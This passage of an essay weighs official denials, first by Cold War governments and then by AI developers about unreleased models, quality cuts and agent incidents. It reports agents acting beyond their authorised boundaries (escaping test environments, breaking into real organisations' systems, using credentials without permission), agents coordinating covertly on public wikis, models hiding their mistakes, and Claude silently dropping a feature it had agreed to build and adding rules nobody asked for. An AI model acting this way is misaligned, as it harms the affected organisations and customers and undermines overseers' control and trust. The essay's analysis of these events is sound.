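| Denial | What the government stood to gain | Who could check | What settled it | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: the U-2 was a weather plane (1960) | A summit, an ally's cooperation | The Soviet Union, which held the pilot | The pilot's capture, then a US admission | 4 days | Contradicted |
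| US: the NSA does not collect data on millions of Americans (2013) | Secrecy for the phone programme | Officials and senators with clearance | Leaked documents | Under 3 months | Contradicted |
| USSR: the Krasnoyarsk radar tracks satellites (1980s) | Keeping the radar without admitting a treaty violation | American satellites, and visitors from 1987 | A Soviet admission | About 6 years | Contradicted |
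| USSR: tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk deaths (1980) | Avoiding blame for a banned weapons programme | Almost nobody outside the state until 1992 | Yeltsin's admission, then a field study | 12 to 14 years | Contradicted |
| US: no germ warfare in Korea (1951–53) | Its reputation abroad | The accusers, who held the territory | Soviet documents, later a Chinese memoir | About 46 years | Borne out |
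| Iraq: no banned weapons (2002) | An end to sanctions, no invasion | UN inspectors, in part | A search of the occupied country | Under 2 years | Borne out |

For all four false denials, someone speaking for the government eventually admitted that the denial was false. Confirming the two true denials took a foreign army's occupation of Iraq and documents from a rival's archive.

### Whom leaders lie to

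The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *Why Leaders Lie* that leaders seldom lie to other countries and seem more inclined to lie to their own people, although he had expected to find plenty of lying between states. A Christian Science Monitor article, also titled *Why Leaders Lie*, summarises his explanation that citizens tend to believe their leaders, whereas governments judge rivals by their military capabilities, which are easier to verify than intentions.

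The six cases fit this explanation better than they fit the claim about how often leaders lie. The Soviet government was never fooled about the U-2 and had protested about earlier flights. American analysts dismissed the meat story within weeks, and examining the radar was enough to disprove the satellite-tracking story. The people misled were mostly members of the public, along with some scientists. Iraq fits less well, because its rivals misjudged its capabilities by disbelieving a true statement.

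The intended audience of each lie is harder to identify. Clapper's answer was meant for the American public, since the committee could learn the truth in private, and the story about the radar was meant for the US government. The U-2 and Sverdlovsk stories were meant for everyone. Posters in Sverdlovsk warned residents about uninspected meat while TASS addressed the rest of the world. Mearsheimer's definition of lying between states covers lies that statesmen and diplomats tell one another, but the Monitor's reviewer objects that much government communication now goes through the media.

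Mearsheimer concedes that nobody can measure how often leaders lie to each other. A count of lies would also have to allow for how much leaders say to each audience. A government that makes 1,000 statements to its public and 50 to a rival, and lies in 2% of the first and 10% of the second, tells four times as many lies at home, even though each statement abroad is five times as likely to be a lie. For someone weighing a particular denial, the rate of lying matters more than the number of lies. The New Rambler Review's *The Bodyguard of Lies* describes the book as a set of plausible hypotheses that Mearsheimer leaves others to test, and six cases can't test them.

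### "Until it has been officially denied"

A well-known piece of advice is to believe nothing until it has been officially denied. People often credit it to Otto von Bismarck, as The Week's *Wit & Wisdom* does, or to the British journalist Claud Cockburn. But Cockburn, as quoted by Quotewise, wrote only that he had often heard the advice. Popik, in *Nobody believes a rumor here (in Washington) until it’s officially denied*, found a Washington version from 1958 by the lawyer Edward Cheyfitz.

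Taken literally, the saying means that officials are more likely to deny a true allegation than a false one, so a denial has a likelihood ratio above 1. Popik explains the joke by saying that officials ignore rumours without substance, much as companies leave weak short-seller reports unanswered. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 allegations are true, and that officials deny 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. They would then issue 270 false denials and 280 true ones, and a denial would raise the probability of guilt from 30% to 49%.

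The saying is much less useful for accusations that a government can't ignore. The United States could not have left a charge of germ warfare unanswered, and the Security Council required Iraq to respond. If innocent governments always deny such accusations, a denial can't raise the probability of guilt. Someone who followed the saying in 1952 or 2002 would have believed in weapons attacks that never happened or in weapons that no longer existed. Following it would have led to the right conclusion in the other four cases, but other evidence usually led there too, such as the radar being visible from space.

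### What could have told them apart at the time

Knowing the type of government would not have helped to tell the true denials from the false ones. The United States made two false denials and one true one, and so did the two authoritarian governments combined. Past behaviour was also a poor guide, since Iraq had a long record of concealment but was telling the truth. Confident or detailed denials were no more likely to be true. The State Department's sweeping "there never has been" was false, an equally sweeping denial about Korea was true, and the false meat story included case numbers and autopsies.

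Two things look more promising, the first being whether the physical evidence fits the government's own explanation. The radar was in the wrong place and of the wrong type for tracking satellites. At Sverdlovsk, American analysts had satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound, although that evidence was secret and an outside expert found it unconvincing. Clapper gave no explanation to test, and Khrushchev had the evidence against the U-2 story.

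The second is whether the government allowed outsiders to check. Iraq admitted inspectors and the United States asked for an investigation in Korea, while the Soviet Union kept foreign investigators out of Sverdlovsk for more than a decade. But the Soviets let members of Congress into Krasnoyarsk two years before they admitted the violation, and they also refused access when they had little to hide. In 1985 the Pentagon published a claim that lasers at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range, could attack satellites. Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see that this was wrong, but Hoffman found that Central Committee staff objected because visitors would realise how old the equipment was. When an American group went in 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel called what he saw "sort of a relic".

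Six cases are too few to show which of these signs is reliable. There are 15 ways to pick two cases out of six, so a sign that appeared in exactly two of them would have a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7%, of matching the two true denials by luck. Someone who tried five unrelated signs of this kind would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck.

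## AI developers' denials about capabilities and training

American satellites could photograph the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the pictures alone cast doubt on the Soviet account of it. Outsiders have no comparable view of an AI model in training. They learn what it can do when the developer releases it or when staff talk, so almost no outsider can check a denial about an unreleased model. After release, millions of customers can see how the model behaves, but not why. When they complain, the developer can admit that something went wrong and deny only that it was intentional.

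### Q* and the letter to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that several staff researchers had written to the board beforehand to warn of a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a project called Q*, which could reportedly pass basic mathematics tests. Some staff thought it might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match humans on unfamiliar tasks.

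After Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged in an internal email that a project called Q* existed, according to Fortune (2023). An unnamed source told The Verge that the board never received the researchers' reported warning letter about Q*, so it played no part in Sam Altman's firing. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* includes both this denial and Reuters' acknowledgment that it had not seen the letter.

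The anonymous rebuttal is unofficial and narrow. Even if it was accurate, researchers could have written a letter that never reached the board, and their fears about Q* could have been justified. The board members and the letter's authors could have confirmed or refuted the rebuttal. The internal email is better evidence, at least that the project was real, because OpenAI had little reason to tell its own staff about a project that didn't exist.

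OpenAI released o1, the first of its models built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. The 2023 reports were therefore right that OpenAI was making progress in mathematical reasoning. This is still weak evidence about the letter, because passing basic mathematics tests falls far short of threatening humanity, and OpenAI would probably have had some project of this kind under way whether or not anyone wrote to the board about it. It remains unresolved whether the denial that the board received a letter was true.

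### Stronger models that the public has not seen

Mills, writing for Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources for three claims about Anthropic and OpenAI:

- Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.
- These models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.
- Many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released.

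Neither company's reply in the article denies any of this. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. This assumes that Anthropic has internal models that need to be made safe, but it doesn't indicate how powerful they are.

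The missing denial is only modest evidence that such models exist. Suppose a reader already thinks it 80% likely that a developer has such a model, and that a developer with one would never deny the report. If a developer without one would deny the report half the time, the missing denial raises the probability to 89%. If it would deny the report only one time in ten, the probability rises to 82%.

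Readers had better evidence that stronger models existed than Anthropic's silence. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased "research" version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. After that, Anthropic could hardly deny having a stronger model. It could have disputed the description "far more powerful", but nobody could show that to be wrong without an agreed measure.

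Anthropic's silence is more informative on the claim about containment. A developer whose models behaved well in testing would have good reason to say so, since customers and regulators both care. But a developer with mixed results might also avoid a flat denial, and Anthropic, now a listed company, can lawfully say nothing, as Basic could during its merger talks. Its silence is therefore some evidence that the tests went badly, though weaker evidence than silence from a company that usually answers such stories in detail.

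The replies contain no denial to classify. Neither company could sensibly deny the claim about employees, because it would have to know what its whole staff believed. In the two-audience game, news of a secret model pleased investors and alarmed regulators. By discussing only safety procedures in its reply, a company may calm regulators without telling investors that the model doesn't exist. Whether either company intended this is unknown.

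### Three bugs in 2025

Customers of AI services often suspect that the developer quietly gives them a weaker version when demand is high, to save computing power. Anthropic has repeatedly denied doing this, and has published more than most companies would about what did go wrong.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ (2025), three separate infrastructure bugs were responsible. In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, and that it closed the incident and published a post-mortem on 17 September.

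The second version of Anthropic's denial was narrower than the first. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the earlier version, in which Anthropic wrote that it would "never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". The post-mortem, which Willison also quotes, left out "other factors" and said Anthropic would never reduce quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". A deliberate cut in quality for another reason, such as faster replies, would contradict the earlier version but not the later one.

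In both statements, Anthropic concedes that users were right that answers had got worse, but denies that it was rationing quality. Only its own staff could have checked that denial. Customers could confirm that the answers improved after the fixes, but the answers would also have improved if the company had been rationing quality and then stopped.

The post-mortem still deserves more weight than the denial inside it. Suppose a reader accepts that quality fell and thinks it 30% likely that Anthropic lowered it on purpose. A bare denial hardly changes that estimate, but a detailed account of specific bugs is harder to produce if the bugs weren't the cause. If a company that lowered quality on purpose would publish such an account a third of the time, perhaps because it also had real bugs, and an innocent company would do so 90% of the time, the probability falls to 14%. These numbers are invented,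 but it is fairly safe to conclude that the account lowers the probability.

The verdict is nevertheless unresolved, because all the evidence about the cause comes from the company that issued the denial.

### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

The next round of complaints was longer and harder on Anthropic. It concerned Claude Code, a tool that reads, writes and runs software on a developer's own computer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that by mid-April 2026 many heavy users said it ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes.

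The most detailed complaint was an analysis on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that from late February into early March Claude shifted from reading several files before changing code to editing almost at once, and it linked this to less "thinking" by the model. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data. He said the model's reasoning hadn't been reduced, and Anthropic had only stopped showing users the full record of it.

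Cherny also said that Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting in early March, after users complained that Claude was using too many tokens (the units of text that a model processes, which customers pay for or get in limited amounts). The reply to Laurenzo may be correct if it referred only to the display change, but it is hard to reconcile with a lower effort setting if it referred to how much Claude was reasoning overall. Outsiders couldn't settle this because Anthropic had hidden the record they would have needed.

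On 23 April the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the trouble to three changes.

| Change | In force | Deliberate? | Effect that Anthropic conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes, to shorten long waits | Slightly lower intelligence in its own tests |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Clearing it once was. A bug cleared it on every later turn | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
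| An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words | 16 to 20 April | Yes, to make answers shorter | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The same post states, "We never intentionally degrade our models." This is accurate in a narrow sense, since Anthropic changed only the settings and instructions around the models. But two of the three changes were deliberate, and before it lowered effort to medium, Anthropic knew from its own testing that the medium setting did slightly worse. Most people who pay for Claude Code would call that an intentional reduction in quality, even if it was small and made for a decent reason.

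Anthropic had announced the cut through a message inside the product, and the post that contains the denial also sets out the evidence against a broad reading of it. On its own, though, the denial seems true but misleading. A spokesperson had already been saying publicly that Anthropic didn't degrade its models to serve demand better, and someone who heard only that would not have guessed that the default had gone down.

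Anthropic's motive is less clear. Users suspected that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes. Both explanations can be true. Lower effort uses fewer tokens, which shortens customers' waits and also saves the company computing power, so nobody could tell from the effects which benefit had persuaded Anthropic to make the change.

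The case also shows how an honest company can deny a real fault. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Many staff were using a different build from the public one. The bug that wiped Claude's reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, and an unrelated experiment and a display change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers might have noticed it. A spokesperson who said in late March that nothing was broken could have been sincere. Nolan writes that the company implied for weeks that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, claims that its own post-mortem contradicts.

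Users couldn't reliably judge the size of the decline either. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said a team there had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security firm, found no real change between models. The newest, Opus 4.7, introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Veracode compared models and the faults were in the product built around them. No single customer could notice a 3% drop. If Claude normally succeeded at 60% of tasks, reliably detecting a fall of three percentage points would take roughly 4,200 tasks before the change and as many after it.

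Anthropic first implied that there was no problem, then said it had made changes for users' benefit, and finally admitted to three missteps. Its account became more damaging to the company at each step, which fits Kartik's model of costly lying.

### Hidden limits in June 2026

Less than seven weeks after saying "We never intentionally degrade our models", Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it had set up to degrade its answers to certain requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer discloses safety information. According to that paragraph, when Fable 5 detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it would give a weaker answer without telling the user.

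Fable 5 openly passed requests on other sensitive subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, to a less powerful model. But for AI development, the system card said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It said Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity using steering vectors, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

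The backlash began within hours, and on 10 June, the day after release, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

The April statement could still have been accurate if it covered only the day it was issued. But customers naturally take such a statement as a promise, and read that way, it was contradicted in June. Companies seldom say whether they are describing the present or making a promise.

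Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the hidden limits itself, since nobody had accused it of anything. If it had left the paragraph out, exposure would have been unlikely. An engineer who got a poor answer about training infrastructure would most likely have concluded that the model wasn't very good at the subject. But the disclosure also showed that Anthropic could covertly weaken answers and had been willing to, which gave people a lasting reason to believe the next allegation.

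### "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work"

On 24 November 2026, the startup founder Pietro Schirano alleged on X that Claude models would try to "sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for AI research. He had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that handed such work to rival models. Other users said they had seen the same thing, and many suspected Anthropic of protecting itself from competitors.

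Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, answered the next day that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". He added that the company had limited some research skills in training its latest public model, Fable 5.2. A longer post followed on 27 November, and most outlets picked up its sentence "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes that sentence along with the company's explanation. Arbus wrote that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task.

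*Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), published by the German technology site KIberblick, notes that Anthropic had issued no formal company statement, although Arbus wrote as "we". A public post by a spokesperson is still an official denial.

The word "sabotage" covered several allegations at once, and Anthropic answered them differently.

| Allegation | Anthropic's answer | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
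| Anthropic trained Claude to ruin certain work | Denied | Nothing direct |
| Anthropic weakens answers about AI research as it serves them | Denied since the June reversal | A notice when Claude refuses or hands a request to another model |
| Anthropic held back Claude's AI research skills in training | Admitted when it launched Fable 5.2 | Scores on research benchmarks |
| Claude makes changes that nobody asked for and doesn't report them | Partly admitted, as "overcaution" | Full logs of a session |

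A statement that Claude "has not been trained to" undermine users' projects can be true even if Claude sometimes undermines them, because training can produce behaviour that the developer did not intend.

The clearest example came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI and was trying to add race and IQ filters to its product. Kozloski wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. In the exchange he posted, Claude seemed to agree to add the race policy, then removed it without saying so. Many people thought the filters were a bad idea, but if the description is accurate, Claude gave the customer something other than what it had agreed to build, without warning. Whether the cause was an Anthropic policy or a rule Claude had invented makes little practical difference to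 the customer. Arbus replied that mistakes of this kind weren't sabotage, which is largely a dispute over what the word means.

The accusers had weak evidence. In the blog post *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026), who works with these models, found only screenshots and hearsay, with no full session records or repeatable experiments. One developer compared a model that Claude had looked after for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. This was a single pair of runs, in which the two agents may have made many different choices. The same developer then asked Gemini, a competing product, to audit other projects that Claude had worked on.

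Some users took Claude's apologies as confessions of sabotage. Breunig points out that a model nearly always apologises to an annoyed user, even for a good decision, so an apology is almost no evidence either way. In Breunig's own experiments, Claude had silently changed several variables between runs after an offhand remark. GPT and GLM models caused similar trouble, as did models with their safety restrictions removed. This suggests that at least some of what users called sabotage happens because agents are built to act without asking, not because Claude is protecting Anthropic's business.

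At launch, Anthropic said that the limits on Fable 5.2 covered areas such as optimising code for AI chips and improving the design of large language models, where the model performs about as well as the older Opus 5.5. It denied that they affected ordinary machine learning research or coding agents. KIberblick doubts that the company can be sure of this, because nobody knows exactly where the boundary runs. A limit meant for a few advanced skills could affect work that a user considers routine. Breunig cites benchmarks of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The announced limits would be expected to lower those scores, so the results can't show whether the limits also affect other work.

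Arbus suggested that users ask Claude to list the rules it had made for itself and remove the ones they didn't want, which anyone can test. Arbus also suggested sending Anthropic the ID of a suspicious session, which may help to fix bugs but isn't verification. Users who want an independent answer would do better to publish the whole session.

The denial has been neither confirmed nor disproved. Anthropic's disclosures in June made it reasonable to take the accusation seriously. But the company had just announced its limits on AI research openly, after an embarrassing reversal over hiding them, so hiding another set would have been a large risk.

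### Did checkable detail help?

| Statement | Who could check | What emerged later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed source: OpenAI's board never received a letter about Q* (2023) | Board members, the letter's authors | Stronger reasoning models, but nothing to settle the point about the letter | Unresolved |
| Anthropic: it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (2025) | Anthropic | Three bugs, by its own account | Unresolved |
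| Anthropic: "We never intentionally degrade our models" (April 2026) | Anthropic, and users who noticed the settings | A deliberate cut in default effort, then hidden limits in June | True but misleading, and contradicted if it was a promise |
| Anthropic: "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" (November 2026) | Anthropic for the training, users with full logs for the behaviour | No public test that others could repeat | Unresolved |

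Statements with more checkable detail did not receive better verdicts. The statement that fared worst came in the most detailed document, which gave dates, version numbers and the text of the faulty instruction. The anonymous rebuttal about Q* gave no detail and has not been disproved. This is the selection problem again, because the April post gave readers the facts they needed to find the exception to "never", and a developer that published nothing would have had a cleaner record. Three of the four statements are Anthropic's, but the verdicts don't show that its denials are less reliable than those of companies that explain less.

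The detail was useful mostly as evidence for what Anthropic admitted. Customers could match the dates and version numbers to the weeks when they had problems. But they didn't show why the company had made a change, and its denial was about motive. To support the denial, Anthropic would have to release something that could prove it wrong, such as records of whether answer quality fell when its servers were busiest, or let an outsider test it.

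## AI developers' denials about incidents and internal disputes

An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) leaves traces when it acts on somebody else's website, while a developer's training records stay inside the company. In 2026 outsiders used such traces to check some of OpenAI's statements about its agents and to find things it had not mentioned. They had no comparable way to check its statements about its lawyers, its teams or its reasons for firing people.

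### What Congress asked OpenAI

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in to its systems and said it suspected an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and searched for the answers elsewhere.

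On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House members sent Sam Altman 23 questions and asked OpenAI to release its logs. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the letter. Several of the questions were partly or wholly about other cases, including these three:

- Question 4: how often had these models, or related ones, reached the open internet from a training or evaluation environment without authorisation?
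- Question 13: how often in the past year had an internally deployed model or agent acted outside its authorised boundary, in training, evaluation or internal use, and whom had OpenAI told?
- Question 18: had OpenAI's agents affected other companies in similar ways, for example by breaching their systems?

OpenAI replied on 31 August, citing its own reports, a conference talk, and a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that covered only 26 June to 13 July. It also told the members that engineers were building automated shutdown procedures, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported. On other cases, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. Two days after the reply, Casar (2026) complained that the company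 hadn't released the logs and had left key questions unanswered.

### The German wiki

In late August the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found thousands of posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers that anyone could edit. The group had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the group's figures. The agents posted on the wiki about 17,000 times, starting on 24 May, and used it to share answers to timed tests. Some called themselves "OpenAIResearcher" or similar, and almost all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. A moderator began deleting the pages in June. On 21 June people on OpenAI's own network started browsing the site, and the agents stopped posting the next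 day.

Reuters first reported the incident on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026). The article cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern, but that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

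OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was "unable to meaningfully respond" to a report it hadn't seen because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. That is a fair reason not to discuss the report's details, but it isn't a denial, and OpenAI didn't need the report to say whether its agents had posted on the wiki. The company already knew enough to say that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that breach. It had also analysed some of the material the day before, and used that analysis to reject an outside expert's view that the agents' tampering with the site was attempted hacking.

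The most direct denial was: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The sources had described resistance to widening the inquiry from people who included "legal advisers". The denial could be accurate if the lawyers had let staff investigate the wiki but opposed a broader search, or if the resistance had come from executives or outside counsel. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported a denial that company lawyers had pressured employees who knew about the wiki. If that refers to the same sentence, the article reported a broader denial than the original.

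On 5 September OpenAI confirmed on X that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, and said that its disclosure practices needed to expand. It did not say when it had found out. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately reply when asked what it had known or why it had waited. OpenAI had never denied that the agents were its own, so the confirmation did not reverse a denial. But anyone who had heard only the first line of the previous day's response might have thought that the company had not known about the wiki.

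Four days later, Satter and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported that six sets of investigators had found more than ten further sites. Their counts differed, with one researcher listing 18 and Nightingale 23, and Reuters couldn't verify each site. OpenAI replied that a broader review was under way and had found nothing else "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". Nobody in the article had alleged a second breach on that scale, and OpenAI's statement would be true however many more sites its agents had used.

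| OpenAI's statement | What it denied | What it left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to Congress, 31 August | Nothing about the wiki | How many other cases there were, and what happened in them |
| Replies to Reuters, 4 September | That its legal team discouraged investigation, that the wiki was related to Hugging Face, and that the tampering was attempted hacking | Whether the agents were its own, and when it found out |
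| Post on X, 5 September | Nothing | When it found out, and what it knew |
| Reply to Reuters, 9 September | That it had found anything else as severe or as large as Hugging Face | How many sites its agents used, and whether it was contacting their owners |

### What remains disputed about the wiki

Whether the denial about the legal team is true remains unresolved. Both sides of that dispute are inside OpenAI, and the accusers are anonymous. OpenAI confirmed within a day that its agents had used the wiki, which makes the rest of Reuters' story somewhat more credible. But the agents' posts on a public website aren't evidence of what a lawyer said in a meeting.

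It is also unclear when the company learned of the wiki. The network records suggest that some employees had noticed it by 21 June, but Reuters' sources said officials had learned of it "weeks" before 4 September. Both could be right if the news was slow to reach senior staff. OpenAI describes a similar delay in its account of the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board on the company's internal systems, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't realise what that meant.

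If the people who drafted the reply to Congress knew about the wiki, they chose to leave it out. If they didn't know, the company couldn't give an accurate account of its own agents, and even a sincere denial from it would have been unreliable. The footnote about May and June doesn't settle the question, because its dates fit the wiki but also fit the internal message board that OpenAI had already disclosed.

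The date on another document, OpenAI's incident report about the wiki, might help. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed that it had received the report but wouldn't say when. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites, and why it hadn't disclosed this.

OpenAI explained its silence by saying it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended, as a research question to cover in publications. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. That distinction may explain why the company made no announcement in June, but it doesn't explain the reply to Congress, because Question 13 covered any action outside an authorised boundary, including in training, whatever the company called it.

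The wiki fits questions 4 and 18 less neatly. The researchers who found the posts think the agents had permission to read the web but not to post on it, so they may not have gained internet access "without authorization" in question 4's sense. Posting on a wiki is also closer to spam than to breaching a company's systems, which is question 18's example. A lawyer could therefore have defended leaving the wiki out of those two answers, but not out of the answer to question 13.

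The statement that the wiki "wasn't related" to Hugging Face may be true if it means that different agents did different things on different systems. But OpenAI's own report lists unauthorised communication between agents as one cause of the Hugging Face breach, and says the behaviour grew during training. The wiki posts look like another case of the same problem, which would make the statement misleading.

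### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026), models had concealed errors, used credentials without authorisation and uploaded material to the public internet. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been too ad hoc and said it would now publish sooner, even before it had fully investigated or resolved an incident. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (AP, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

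A developer's promise to report incidents makes its silence stronger evidence against a rumoured incident. Suppose a reader thinks a rumoured incident is 30% likely to be real and the developer has published nothing about it. If the developer reports one real incident in ten, its silence lowers the probability only to 28%. If it reports nine in ten, the probability falls to 4%. A developer with a good reporting record would therefore have less need to issue denials, because its silence would already be strong evidence against the rumour.

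But OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and the company decides which incidents qualify, so outsiders don't know what share it reports. They can estimate the share from the incidents they find themselves. If independent researchers found ten incidents and OpenAI had already reported nine, the share would probably be high. By that test, it was very low in early September, since OpenAI had publicly reported neither the German wiki nor any of the other sites that investigators found. The test misses incidents that leave no public trace, so it would tend to make a company look more open than it is.

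OpenAI had also said on 5 September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. Four days later Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, told Reuters that the company hadn't contacted him. OpenAI's statement could still have been true, since the company might not have reached Leitner yet, but a site owner can at least check a claim of this kind.

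### Anthropic's three incidents

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to start a review of its own records on 23 July. It covered 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The six runs made up three incidents involving three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

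Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was involved. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

Until the review, neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it had managed to reach knew about the incidents. If someone had asked the company in June whether Claude had ever broken into another organisation's computers, it would probably have issued a sincere but false denial. This is a reason to give little weight to any developer's denial of an incident if the developer hasn't searched its logs.

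Anthropic also says in its post that Claude did not copy itself out or "deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of these cases, and that the company saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The denial about escape may well be right, since a model that finds an open connection does not need to escape.

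The claim that the failure was mainly operational is more debatable, and the post itself contains the best evidence against it. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer model in another incident stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked.

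The denials are unresolved because the evidence for them is Anthropic's reading of its own transcripts. The company promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript within a week, and said it was talking to METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts. The promised transcript came from an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, not the one in which Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic said it couldn't release more at the time without exposing the affected organisations.

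House members also wrote to Anthropic on 10 August. In his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar said that Anthropic had also failed to release its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. Above all, it had not addressed how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, whether it had told anyone, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar made the same complaint about OpenAI's answer to question 13 and gave both companies until 15 September to respond in full.

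Anthropic searched its runs of cybersecurity tests, but Casar asked about models working inside the company, so his question remains unanswered. A developer with a clean record would normally want to tell Congress so, which makes the lack of an answer some evidence that the true answer is embarrassing.

But a published count could also mislead. Suppose one company monitors 95% of what its internal agents do and finds 19 breaches of its boundaries, while another monitors 5% and finds 2. If the unmonitored activity is similar, the first company had about 20 breaches and the second about 40, but the second would look much safer to anyone who saw only the counts. A company that monitors its agents closely therefore has an innocent reason not to give a count alone. It would have less reason to refuse if every company were also asked how much it monitors.

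### "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team"

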